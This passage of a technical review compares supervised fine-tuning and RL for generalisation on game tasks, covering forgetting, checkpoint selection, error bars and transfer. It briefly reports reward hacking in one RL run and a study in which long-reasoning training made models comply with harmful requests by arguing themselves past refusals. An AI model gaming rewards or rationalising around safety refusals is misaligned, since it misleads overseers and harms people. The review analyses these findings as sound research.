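The columns of $V$ are directions in the input and those of $U$ are directions in the output. Both are called singular vectors. $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix passes a signal from each input direction to its output direction. For example, a matrix might triple any signal along one direction and leave the others unchanged. If training turns that direction by ten degrees, the matrix still triples the signal along it, but that signal is now a different mixture of the inputs.

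The strengths hardly changed during fine-tuning, but the directions turned. When Jin and colleagues put the strengths from the early peak back into the final SFT model, there was almost no effect, but restoring the directions had a large effect. In Llama, restoring the directions in the first ten and last five layers recovered some of the lost success under the new card values, but restoring them in the first 30 layers greatly reduced success under the old values. Qwen's success under the new values changed little either way.

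Part of this result follows from the mathematics. If the strengths are nearly identical at both checkpoints, putting back all the early directions restores nearly the whole early matrix, and therefore the early model's behaviour. The partial swaps are more informative because they suggest that different layers matter for the old and the new card values, at least in Llama.

The amount of rotation does not distinguish forgetting from recovery either. In Jin and colleagues' example matrix, the angles are almost the same after SFT and after RL. They write that their experiments do not amount to "a complete causal theory" and name other possible influences, such as the reward and the mix of training data.

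A better test is to prevent the rotation and see whether the model still forgets. When Jin and colleagues removed the part of each SFT update that would rotate the strongest directions, success under the new values was higher at nine of 12 checkpoints. At checkpoint 800 it was 11.5% instead of 6.0%, with no loss under the old values. Success under the new values still fell to 7.7% by checkpoint 1,200, so preventing the rotation slowed the forgetting but did not stop it.

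A follow-up from Jin's group, *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), adds a penalty to the SFT loss instead:

$$\lambda\,\lVert U_k^{\top}(W-W_0)V_k\rVert_F^2$$

Here $W_0$ is the matrix before fine-tuning, $U_k$ and $V_k$ hold its $k$ strongest directions, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the double bars stand for the sum of the squared entries. If $k$ covers every direction, this becomes the L2 penalty that Lin and colleagues tried. After SFT on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.4 on six other benchmarks with the penalty and 52.7 without it, compared with 54.1 before training. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 43.4 with the penalty and 43.3 without it, both higher than before training. These gains are small, and the penalty also limits changes in strength, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rotation.

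### A dip followed by a recovery

Ren and colleagues report nearly the opposite curve in a paper listed for ICML 2026. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 640 steps on 20,480 mathematics problems with long chains of thought, and tested it on other subjects during training. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Step | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
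| Before SFT | 77.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 64.2% |
| 20 | 68.2% | 15.5% | 29.3% | 35.6% |
| 80 | 90.6% | 42.0% | 46.1% | 58.2% |
| 160 | 93.4% | 48.2% | 51.7% | 61.7% |
| 640 | 95.3% | 54.5% | 63.4% | 68.4% |

A researcher who tested the model only after one pass through the data, at step 80, would conclude that SFT had taught it mathematics but made it worse at following instructions. Testing it again after seven more passes would reverse the second conclusion. The three runs differed by only a few points at each step, so the dip in instruction following was not caused by one unusual run.

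Answer length helps explain the dip. The model's answers to science questions averaged about 1,000 tokens before SFT, 23,300 by step 20, and 9,000 by the end. Ren and colleagues argue that the model first copies the look of long reasoning and only later learns to use it. In one geometry problem, the model at step 40 ran out of space after repeatedly returning to an equation it could not solve. At step 640, it made an arithmetic mistake on the same problem, found it by checking with a second method, and corrected it.

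Ren and colleagues trained one model for eight passes through 2,500 problems and another for one pass through 20,000, with the same number of steps and the same batch size. The model that saw fewer problems more often scored 59.9% in science, against 46.8% for the other, so repetition did not lead it merely to memorise the problems.

The stopping point can even decide the contest between SFT and RL. Ren and colleagues also trained the model with GRPO on the same problems for 640 steps, and its final programming score was 44.0%. In the matching SFT run, the score was 14.8% at step 20, 43.3% at step 80 and 55.1% at step 640. SFT therefore loses badly, roughly draws or wins, depending on the checkpoint. (It also had the advantage of solutions from a larger model, and the two methods did not use equal computation.)

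### What could reconcile the two results

The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the curve.

| | Jin and colleagues, General Points | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training answers | Short, without reasoning | Reasoning of up to 16,384 tokens |
| Change in the test | New card values in the same game | A different subject |
| Does the trained habit give wrong answers in the test? | Yes, if the model counts a king as 10 | Not usually |
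| Score on the test before SFT | About zero, because of the format | Often substantial |
| Typical curve | Rise, then fall | Fall, then rise |

The most convincing explanation is that the training rule in General Points conflicts with the test rule. SFT strengthens the model's habit of counting a king as 10, which is wrong in the test. Practice at mathematical reasoning does not conflict with answering a science question in this way, and once the model has learned to finish its reasoning, that skill can help in both subjects.

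Another experiment by Ren and colleagues supports this. They removed the long reasoning from the same training data and kept the short worked solutions. Science and programming scores then did not dip sharply or decline later. The long reasoning therefore seems to cause the dip, and training on short answers alone does not always lead to a decline. But these solutions still contained written steps, unlike the answers in General Points.

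Scores can still fall late in training when the model learns from long reasoning. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes, the programming score recovered from its dip, reached 51.3% and then fell to 30.9%. Performance in mathematics also got worse, as in ordinary overfitting, whereas success under the old card values in General Points kept improving.

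The starting model matters too. In a test much closer to Ren and colleagues' design, Jin and colleagues applied SFT on mathematical reasoning and tested the models on other subjects. Qwen2.5-7B's average on six other benchmarks fell from 55.3 to 51.1, and RL brought it back to 54.6. The 55.3 appears to be the score before any SFT, so there was no early rise. A three-billion-parameter model kept getting worse at following instructions, from 54.2 before SFT to 39.4 at checkpoint 2,400.

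Small models recovered poorly in the other study as well. Ren and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 14.3% to 6.2% in science and recovered only to 9.4%. They also started from models that had not been instruction-tuned, which have less to lose from narrow training. Jin's Qwen models apparently were instruction-tuned, because *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports identical scores for the instruction-tuned version.

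*Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (Shen, June 2026) shows how much changing the training recipe can affect results within a single study. Shen trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 1,100 solutions to geometry problems with diagrams and tested it on MathVista, a broader set of visual mathematics questions. The model had scored 68.6 on MathVista before SFT.

| SFT recipe | MathVista score | Change |
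|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 70.7 | +2.1 |
| 200 steps | 59.1 | −9.5 |
| 100 steps, with added general instructions in the prompt | 65.4 | −3.2 |

Doubling the training from 100 to 200 steps lowered the score by 11.6 points, turning a small gain into a large loss. This is consistent with the early peak in General Points. Adding instructions to the prompt also turned the gain into a loss, without any extra steps. Each recipe had only one training run, so the small differences may not be reliable, but the 11.6-point drop is hard to dismiss.

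Neither Jin and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues used SFT to train a model on General Points with chains of thought and a fixed card rule, then tested it under new card values at many checkpoints. This experiment would best separate their explanations. A late decline in success would suggest that the conflict between the rules caused the decline in the original experiments. If success kept rising, the lack of written reasoning would be the more likely cause.

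## How can a score on either version mislead?

A success rate depends on which puzzles the researchers tested, which checkpoint they chose and what they counted as a success. Each of these choices can change the result of a comparison between SFT and RL, even when every published figure is correct.

### How much could be luck?

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of a score. For a success rate of 15% on Jin and colleagues' 234 hands, it runs from roughly 10% to 20%.

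Chu and colleagues don't say how many hands they tested, either in their paper or in the notes with their code. But their results for text cards are consistent with a test of 234 hands, the number Jin and colleagues used when they repeated the experiment.

| Model | Published score, new card values | Hands solved, if there were 234 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared start | 11.5% | 27 | 2.1 points |
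| After further SFT | 3.4% | 8 | 1.2 points |
| After RL | 15.0% | 35 | 2.3 points |

With 234 hands, the possible scores are 0.43 percentage points apart. A score rounded to a tenth of a point would match one of them by chance about one time in four, and three such scores would all match about one time in 80. The scores for card images do not match (11.2% would be 26.2 hands), so those tests probably used a different number of hands.

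The same check reveals an error by Jin and colleagues. One of their appendices reports a score of 1.28% on a test of 24 problems, but a single success out of 24 would be 4.2%. Three successes out of 234 would give 1.28%.

To judge the difference between two models, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines their standard errors:

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

On the counts above, the model solved 19 fewer hands after further SFT, a drop of 8.1 points with a standard error of 2.4. After RL it solved 8 more, a gain of 3.4 points with a standard error of 3.1. The drop is 3.4 standard errors, too large to attribute to which hands were drawn. The gain is only 1.1 standard errors, so the true effect of RL on text cards could be anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 10. RL also improved scores on card images and in the navigation task, so luck is unlikely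 to explain the whole pattern.

This formula treats the two tests as separate samples. If both models played the same hands, Miller recommends comparing them hand by hand, because hands that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other. Suppose the RL-trained model solved 12 hands that the starting model missed, and missed 4 that the starting model solved. The gain of 8 hands would then be about two standard errors. If it solved 20 new hands and missed 12 that the starting model solved, the same gain would be only about 1.4 standard errors, and the published totals are consistent with either case.

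A larger test would help. If each model were given separate hands, a gain of this size would reach two standard errors at about 800 hands per model. Only 1,105 different hands contain a face card (the 1,820 possible hands minus the 715 without one), and some of those have no solution. Researchers could test the models on all the solvable ones, which would remove any chance variation from the choice of hands.

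Some luck would remain, because a model that samples its answers can solve a hand on one try and miss it on the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software package for such statistics, two scores from the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Taking several answers per hand reduces this noise. In an example by Miller, where the chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, taking four answers per question instead of one halves the variance (the square of the standard error).

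The usual formula for the standard error is unreliable for scores at or near 0% or 100%. Lin and colleagues' fixed-prompt models scored 0% on Sokoban boards with renamed moves, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. But if the test had 100 boards, a model with a true success rate of 3% would still score zero about one time in 20 ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$).

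None of these calculations covers chance differences between training runs, such as the order of the examples. A larger test measures one trained model more precisely, but another run of the same method may produce a different model. Researchers usually check this by repeating the training with different seeds, the starting values of the random-number generator. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. For three runs, *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) gives a 95% interval for the true standard deviation of about half to more than six times the observed value.

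### Choosing the best checkpoint

Lin and colleagues choose each method's checkpoint by its average score on the same seven tests that they use to grade the method, which biases the scores upwards.

Part of the bias comes from chance. Suppose 15 checkpoints each have a true success rate of 20%, and each plays its own 100 boards. Each score has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the best of the 15 will average about 27%. A mean over seven such tests varies less, so choosing the checkpoint with the best mean would add only about 2.6 points to each of its scores. If all the checkpoints played the same boards, the bias would be smaller still.

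The rest of the bias comes from real differences between checkpoints, and larger tests do not remove it. In one SFT run by Jin and colleagues, success under the new card values fell from 16.2% to 4.7%. A researcher who chooses a checkpoint by its score under the new values reports 16.2%. A developer who knows only the old values would choose checkpoint 1,200, which scores best under those, and get 4.7%. *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026), a study of anomaly detection, calls such a difference the "oracle bonus", which here is 11.5 points.

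*HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising people's activities from sensor data, does not count choosing a model by its test score as valid benchmarking, because information about the test leaks into the choice. The best checkpoint on the test is still the right one to examine for whether SFT ever produces a model that copes with new card values, but not for estimating the performance a developer would get without knowing those values in advance.

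The bias from picking the best checkpoint matters for gaps of a few points between methods, but it can't explain Lin and colleagues' largest effects, such as the difference between 0% and 92%. Selecting checkpoints the same way for SFT and RL doesn't fully cancel the bias, because a method with more checkpoints or more erratic scores gains more from the selection.

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the checkpoint on one change to the task and reporting its score on another. In Sokoban, they could choose the checkpoint by its success rate with numbered moves, then report its success rate with letters and random symbols on different boards. In General Points, they could choose the checkpoint with face cards worth 5 and report its score with face cards worth 7.

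Choosing a checkpoint by its score on a different rule change works only if the two changes test similar abilities. Validation with face cards worth 5 would be little help in finding the best checkpoint for values of 11, 12 and 13, because it introduces no new numbers. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), models chosen by their accuracy on one held-out combination of attributes fell an average of 9.97 points short of the best available, slightly worse than the 9.26 points for models chosen on ordinary validation data. Using several rule changes for validation would be safer than using one.

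Choosing checkpoints on validation data that resemble the training data can miss much of the available gain. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), this method captured about 53% of the gain in one kind of test and 26% in another. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss can even be worse than keeping the final one, by an average of 0.76 points of accuracy in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*.

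### One step or the whole puzzle?

Chu and colleagues score General Points by the hand but mostly score navigation by the step. If a model gets each step right with a probability of 0.9, and errors are independent, its chance of completing a ten-step route is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

By the same calculation, RL's gain per step in the text version of the navigation task, from 80.8% to 91.8%, would raise success on ten-step routes from 12% to 43%. In the version with street photographs, RL raised accuracy per step under the new direction words from 35.7% to 45.0%, but the model still completed no more than 1% of whole routes after either SFT or RL.

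Steps on the same route also tend to succeed or fail together, so 1,000 steps from 100 routes provide less information than 1,000 independent tests. When Miller allowed for similar grouping in a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

Accuracy per move would also be a poor measure in Sokoban because some moves matter far more than others. A model could match the search program on nine moves out of ten and still lose every board if the tenth traps the box. Another model could differ from the program at several points and still win every time by taking a different route of the same length.

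### One attempt or several?

When a model gets several attempts, the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. To estimate it, researchers generate $n$ answers to each puzzle, where $n$ is at least $k$, and count the correct ones, $c$. They then average this quantity over the puzzles:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. If a model gives ten answers to a hand and two are correct, pass@5 for that hand is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The five attempts that Chu and colleagues allow are not quite the same as pass@5, because their model receives its earlier failures as input.

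Models with the same pass@1 can differ greatly in pass@k:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 10% chance on every hand | 10% | 41% | 81% |
| Always solves a tenth of the hands, never the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The choice of measure can also decide whether RL seems to have worked. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning with SFT, then trained it further with RL. RL barely changed the model's average pass@k on six mathematics tests, from 62.5 to 62.9, where a problem counts as solved if any of 4 to 16 attempts succeeds. The average success rate of a single attempt rose more, from 37.8 to 43.2. RL made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but enabled it to solve few new ones.

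### Reward is not success

Training curves often plot the reward, which includes partial credit. Under Lin and colleagues' scheme for General Points, a model that goes from writing illegal formulas (−3) to legal ones with the wrong result (+1) gets halfway to the full reward (+5) without solving any hands.

Jin and colleagues show an RL run without SFT in which the reward keeps rising while the success rate stays low or flat. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the model earns reward without doing the task. Partial credit for format and numbers could also produce this curve in a model that is learning the task but can't yet do the arithmetic.

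### Does a good SFT score predict a good RL result?

Developers often choose the SFT model with the best score and start RL from it. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested this practice on mathematics. They trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with GRPO, and scored them on seven sets of problems. For Llama3-8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

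Repeated data are one cause of the mismatch between scores after SFT and after RL. On one set of problems, Llama models trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5 points lower after SFT than models trained repeatedly on fewer examples, but 5.94 points higher after RL. Short worked solutions had a similar effect. Models learned quickly from these solutions because the text resembled what the models already wrote, but they then gained less from RL than models trained on a random selection.

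Kang and colleagues looked for better predictors of RL results. They fitted a straight line to the results of half the models and used it to predict those of the other half. The table gives the share of the variation in RL results that each measure predicted ($R^2$), where 1 is a perfect prediction.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Success rate after SFT | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
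| Amount and repetition of data | Llama3-8B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Amount and repetition of data | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.58 | not applicable | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.73 | not applicable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is the SFT loss on unseen examples from the same source as the training data. It rose as models repeated their data too many times, even while their success rate kept improving. It can't be used to rank models trained on different selections of examples, because it also depends on how closely each selection resembles the held-out examples.

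The two imaginary models above suggest why pass@k predicts RL results. GRPO needs a mixture of successes and failures among a model's attempts at a hand. With groups of 16 attempts, the size Kang and colleagues used, the model with a 10% chance on every hand would produce that mixture on 81% of hands. The other model would never produce it, so it would learn nothing from RL, although both models start with a 10% success rate.

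The success rate after SFT still ranked the models in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.78, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The gaps between predictors are uncertain, since the first Mistral comparison used only ten models and the 0.29 has a standard error of 0.38. Each RL result is the best of at least four runs, with several checkpoints tested in each, so this study also uses test scores to choose which results to report. It averages over 64 answers per problem, which keeps the part of each score due to luck small.

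Kang and colleagues trained and tested only on mathematics, so their predictors may not work when a rule changes. In General Points, the loss on new hands under the old card values did not show that success under the new values was declining.

A higher score on the training version can even predict a lower score on the changed version. Across the 16 Qwen checkpoints from which Jin and colleagues started GRPO, success under the old card values before RL correlates at −0.72 with success under the new values after RL. The checkpoints come from one SFT run, so they are not 16 independent trials. But a developer who started RL from the highest-scoring checkpoint would have finished with 9.8% under the new values, while another starting point led to 19.7%.

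### What can one infer from a high score on the training version?

A checkpoint that solves 98% of ordinary Sokoban boards should solve nearly all new boards from the same generator, given the same prompt and move limit. We can't infer from that score whether it can solve boards with two boxes or whether it uses the list of moves in the prompt. In General Points, even success on new hands from the same generator is harder to infer from the score, because test hands may repeat training hands.

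A score on a changed version likewise applies only to the change tested. Lin and colleagues' answer-only Qwen model trained on varied prompts would seem to adapt to new card values if it were tested only on face cards worth 5, but not if it were tested only on face cards worth 12.

### A short reporting protocol

The following results would let readers check a claim about generalisation in either game for most of these errors.

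| What to report | How to do it in these games |
|---|---|
| Several variants of each kind of change | Three or more sets of move names; new card values both below and above 10; larger boards and extra boxes tested separately |
| A fake environment | Score the answers to each instruction variant by the training rules as well |
| Scores throughout training | Test every saved checkpoint on every version, and choose one by a rule fixed in advance, on a change kept for that purpose |
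| Several seeds | Repeat the whole of training, including any SFT before RL, and give the result of each run |
| Intervals | State the number of puzzles and attempts, and compare models puzzle by puzzle |
| The untuned model's score | Test it on every version, with a worked example of the answer format in the prompt |

Without the worked example in the last row, a gain that comes from learning the JSON format would look like new skill at arithmetic.

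Repeating the training is the most compute-intensive part of the protocol. Three seeds from a single starting checkpoint would take 12 processor-days with RL runs like those of Jin and colleagues. A team that can do only one run can still follow the rest of the protocol, but it should present its result as a finding about one trained model, since it can't know how much another run of the same method would differ.

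## Does training on such games improve anything else?

A result from Sokoban or General Points can matter outside the game in two ways. Training on the game may make a model better at other tasks, or a finding about training methods may also hold when researchers train models on something else. Both are questions of external validity, that is, whether a result holds outside the experiment that produced it.

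To find out whether a skill transfers, researchers have to train a model on a game and test it on other tasks. Checking whether a finding transfers requires repeating the experiment with other training data, which need not come from a game. Experiments with Sokoban could therefore reveal that fixed prompts harm instruction-following even if the model learned nothing useful from the game.

### Reasoning copied from a number game

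The largest gains outside a game come from Countdown, the relative of General Points in which the target varies. Ren and colleagues took 20,000 Countdown problems, had Qwen3-32B write long solutions to them, and used these for SFT on models that had not yet been instruction-tuned. A solution for making 50 from 4, 7, 9 and 13 might run like this:

- 7 × 9 − 13 = 50, but that leaves the 4 unused, so go back.
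- 13 × 4 = 52, which is two too many.
- 9 − 7 = 2, so 13 × 4 − (9 − 7) = 50. Check: each number appears once.

The game solution contains a dead end, a return to an earlier point (backtracking) and a check, but no mathematics beyond arithmetic. The table compares training on such solutions with training on 20,480 mathematics problems, using either long reasoning or only the short worked solutions that followed it. All the scores are for Qwen3-14B.

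| Test | Before SFT | Countdown, long reasoning | Mathematics, long reasoning | Mathematics, short solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.8% | 91.5% | 95.1% | 82.4% |
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 14.7% | 41.7% | 66.0% | 17.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5% | 43.8% | 55.1% | 40.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 44.1% | 53.0% | 63.3% | 48.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 61.8% | 65.4% | 74.4% | 69.1% |
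| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2% | 61.3% | 68.9% | 71.7% |

(An appendix gives the starting score in science as 41.8%, which would make that gain larger.)

Countdown training raised the score on AIME24 from about four of its 30 problems to twelve or thirteen. It improved mathematics much more than training on short solutions to real mathematics problems did. Ren and colleagues conclude that the training transfers procedures, such as backtracking and checking, which a model can reuse on other subjects if it already has the necessary knowledge.

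The advantage over short solutions is best supported in mathematics, the subject closest to the game. Training on short solutions gave higher scores on MMLU-Pro and, for the smaller Qwen3-8B, in science too (45.1% against 41.6%).

Most of the gain came early. After the first of eight passes through the Countdown data, Qwen3-14B already scored 90.9% on MATH500 and 37.7% on AIME24. The model was probably adopting a way of working more than learning new mathematics.

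The teacher model probably matters more than the game. When Ren and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on the mathematics problems themselves, for the same number of updates, the better run reached 86.6% on MATH500 and 19.7% on AIME24. Copying a reasoning model's work on a toy puzzle worked better than practising real mathematics by trial and error. They warn that GRPO is sensitive to its settings, so this isn't a fair comparison of methods, but the result suggests that much of the benefit came from Qwen3-32B's style of reasoning. They also didn't test the models on Countdown itself, so it is unclear whether those that gained most elsewhere were the best at the game.

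Ren and colleagues counted phrases such as "wait" and "try again" in answers to science questions from the model trained on long mathematical reasoning. The phrases appeared less than once per 1,000 tokens before SFT and nine or ten times afterwards, so the habit of using them carried over to another subject. But they were about as common in wrong answers (9.9) as in right ones (9.2), so the counts are weak evidence that the habit itself improved the answers.

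### Which models gain from Countdown?

Ren and colleagues ran the same Countdown training on five models. Each cell gives the score before and after.

| Model | MATH500 | AIME24 | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.9 → 57.1 | 5.7 → 5.3 | 14.3 → 18.7 | 22.0 → 34.2 | 35.0 → 29.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.8 → 83.8 | 11.0 → 21.0 | 14.6 → 38.6 | 35.5 → 60.3 | 49.2 → 41.4 |
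| Qwen3-8B | 76.8 → 87.6 | 12.0 → 26.0 | 39.7 → 41.6 | 55.2 → 56.6 | 54.8 → 52.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 → 91.5 | 14.7 → 41.7 | 44.1 → 53.0 | 61.8 → 65.4 | 64.2 → 61.3 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 53.7 → 54.5 | 1.7 → 2.3 | 20.9 → 25.3 | 34.3 → 47.5 | 51.1 → 39.6 |

Within the Qwen3 family, the gain on AIME24 grows steadily with size, from zero to 27 points. InternLM2.5-20B is the largest of the five models, but it started out much weaker at mathematics and gained less than a point on either mathematics test. Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that a model needs enough prior ability to benefit from the training, and that parameter count is a poor guide to whether a model has that ability.

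Another possible explanation is that the teacher was a Qwen3 model, so its text may have suited other Qwen models better. That can't fully explain the difference, because InternLM could learn from the same teacher when the examples contained mathematics. Training on the teacher's long mathematical reasoning raised InternLM's MATH500 score to 80.3%.

Some of the other large gains in the table are probably less interesting. GPQA-Diamond offers four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, yet Qwen3-4B started at 14.6%, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer. After SFT on short mathematics solutions, it scored 38.2%, almost the same as after training on Countdown. Most of its 24-point gain in science therefore seems to come from learning to finish and format an answer. The same may be true of InternLM's 13-point gain on MMLU-Pro.

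Instruction-following scores fell in all five models, with InternLM losing 11.5 points. Qwen3-14B's drop of 2.9 points could be chance if taken alone, since it is about one standard error on 541 prompts and had nearly vanished at step 480, when the score was 64.0%. A drop in all five models is less likely to be chance.

The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, seemed to copy reasoning without understanding it. After SFT on long mathematical reasoning, it found the right candidates for a number problem early on, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached its output limit.

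Nearly all the evidence in this section comes from open models of about 3 to 20 billion parameters. It would be risky to assume from the trend with size that larger models would gain even more. The Qwen3 models in this experiment were base models that usually gave short answers, so they had a lot to gain from learning to reason at length, which current frontier models already do.

### A loss of safety, measured on other data

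Ren and colleagues also report that training on long reasoning made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. GPT-4.1 judged the replies to 300 such requests, counting only full compliance. Qwen3-14B complied with 20.0% before SFT, 23.3% after SFT on short mathematics solutions and 53.7% after SFT on the same problems with long reasoning. After the long-reasoning SFT, the model often began with a warning, then produced a justification for answering, such as that the request might be "for educational purposes".

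This result is about the mathematics data. Ren and colleagues did not run the safety test on the models trained on Countdown, so the result is not evidence that practice at a number game makes a model less safe. Their explanation implies that it would, however. They suggest that long reasoning teaches a model to persist through obstacles, and that the model then treats refusal as another obstacle. Countdown solutions contain many examples of persistence, so running the same 300 requests on those models would be a good test of the idea.

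Their supporting measurement is weaker than it looks. A program flagged self-persuasion in 6.3% of replies before long-reasoning training and 67.3% after, but it flagged any reply whose reasoning contained more than two phrases from a list. The list included legal and ethical caveats, and longer reasoning has more room for phrases from it.

### From Sokoban to housework and shopping

In *CAST*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train three separate copies of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one each on Sokoban, Minesweeper and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a jam. They then tested these models, with no further training, on ALFWorld's household tasks and WebShop's online shopping tasks.

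Their method deals with a problem in ordinary GRPO, which gives every move in a game the same credit for the final result. For each position $s$, a solver calculates $N(s)$, the number of moves still needed to win. The score of a move is the amount by which it reduces that number. On the small Sokoban board from earlier in the report, which takes three moves to solve, the possible first moves include these:

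| First move | Moves needed afterwards | Score | Compressed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | +1 | +0.88 |
| Left | 4 | −1 | −0.88 |
| Right, which traps the box | No solution | −3 | −1.82 |

A fatal move loses all the moves that would have led to a win, so on a long puzzle its score could swamp everything else. CAST therefore compresses the scores with the function asinh, which hardly changes small numbers but shrinks large ones. It then adds the result to the usual advantage:

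$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{A}^{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{asinh}\left(N(s_t)-N(s_{t+1})\right)}{\text{RMS}}$$

Here RMS is the root mean square of the compressed scores in the batch, a measure of their typical size, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, so winning remains the main goal. This scheme avoids two faults of the Sokoban reward that Lin and colleagues used. It penalises a wasted step less than a fatal push, and it gives full credit for a move on any shortest route, even if the solver would have picked a different one.

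In Sokoban itself, the model improved from 44.3% to 77.0% on new 6×6 boards with two boxes, and from 16.8% to 34.8% on 7×7 boards with three. DAPO, the GRPO variant that CAST builds on, reached 71.9% and 31.3% without the solver's scores.

The next table shows the transfer results, with all scores averaged over three training runs. GRPO, GSPO and DAPO reward only the outcome, while GiGPO also credits individual moves without using a solver.

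| Training | ALFWorld, after Sokoban | ALFWorld, mean of three games | WebShop, after Sokoban | WebShop, mean of three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 30.2% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| GRPO | 31.5% | 27.2% | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| GSPO | 34.2% | 32.1% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| DAPO | 37.3% | 30.4% | 17.5% | 16.6% |
| GiGPO | 35.6% | 30.9% | 17.2% | 17.9% |
| CAST | 38.4% | 37.9% | 23.2% | 22.7% |

Averaged over both tests and all three games, the untrained model scored 24.5%. CAST brought a modest gain, to 30.3%, while the four other methods scored between 22.4% and 24.7%. Ordinary RL on these games made the model much better at the games but, on average, no better at anything else in the study.

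After training on Sokoban alone, DAPO gained 7.1 points on the household tasks and CAST gained 8.2, so most of the gain there did not depend on the solver. The solver's scores made more difference in WebShop, where CAST gained 4.4 points and DAPO lost 1.3.

Skill at a game did not reliably predict performance on other tasks. After training on Rush Hour, the model trained with GRPO solved 53.8% of new boards and the one trained with GSPO solved only 24.8%, but the GSPO model scored higher on the household tasks, at 40.0% compared with 27.9%. Such erratic differences suggest that chance had a considerable effect on the transfer scores, and the published table doesn't give the spread between runs.

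It is hard to tell what transferred. The household and shopping tests use the same loop as the games, in which the model reads an observation, reasons and puts one action in a marked block. Practice with that loop could explain part of CAST's gain, but it can't explain all of it, because the other RL methods gave the model the same practice without an average gain.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that Sokoban taught the model to check constraints before doing something irreversible. In their example, a customer wants a walnut sofa table. The untrained model buys a brown one, after wrongly concluding that the instructions forbid a second search. The Sokoban-trained model rejects an unsuitable table, searches again and selects walnut before buying. Their interpretation is plausible, but it is based on one chosen example. Counting such recoveries over all 500 shopping tasks would test it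 properly.

Training on the target task is still far more effective. In *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen3 model of the same size scored 83.6% on ALFWorld after GRPO training on that task, compared with 23.4% with prompting alone. On WebShop, the same approach produced 71.1%, compared with 3.9%. The scoring allows repeated tries at a task, so these scores are not comparable with those above, but gains of 60 points or more are much larger than gains of four or eight.

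A large improvement in Sokoban doesn't show that a model has improved at anything else, either. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model reflect on each failed attempt, try again and learn from the successful retries. Trained this way, with no rules in the prompt, the same Qwen3 model that CAST used earned an average Sokoban reward of 0.87, compared with 0.06 after ordinary RL.

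### Do findings from the games recur elsewhere?

Only some of the findings about training on these games have also appeared in other tasks. Agents doing household tasks also kept using old action names. But when Ren and colleagues trained models on long mathematical reasoning, they did not see the early peak found in General Points. Scores on other subjects dipped and then recovered.

Jin and colleagues checked their own main finding, that SFT loses out-of-distribution ability and RL partly restores it. They ran SFT on Open-R1, a public collection of mathematical reasoning, followed by RL on other mathematics problems, and tested the models on six benchmarks outside mathematics. No card game was involved, so this tests the finding and says nothing about whether skill at General Points transfers. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

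| Benchmark | Before SFT | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 33.93 | 32.80 | 33.92 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.37 | 52.13 | 52.31 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 67.14 | 65.71 | 71.43 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 27.65 | 26.42 | 32.10 |
| Safety | 74.50 | 70.10 | 72.90 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 66.96 | 59.50 | 65.20 |
| Average | 55.26 | 51.11 | 54.64 |

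The average benchmark score follows the same pattern as in the game, but results vary between benchmarks. RL restored almost none of the lost instruction-following, while scores on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA ended higher than they started. On the other three benchmarks, RL recovered more than half of the loss.

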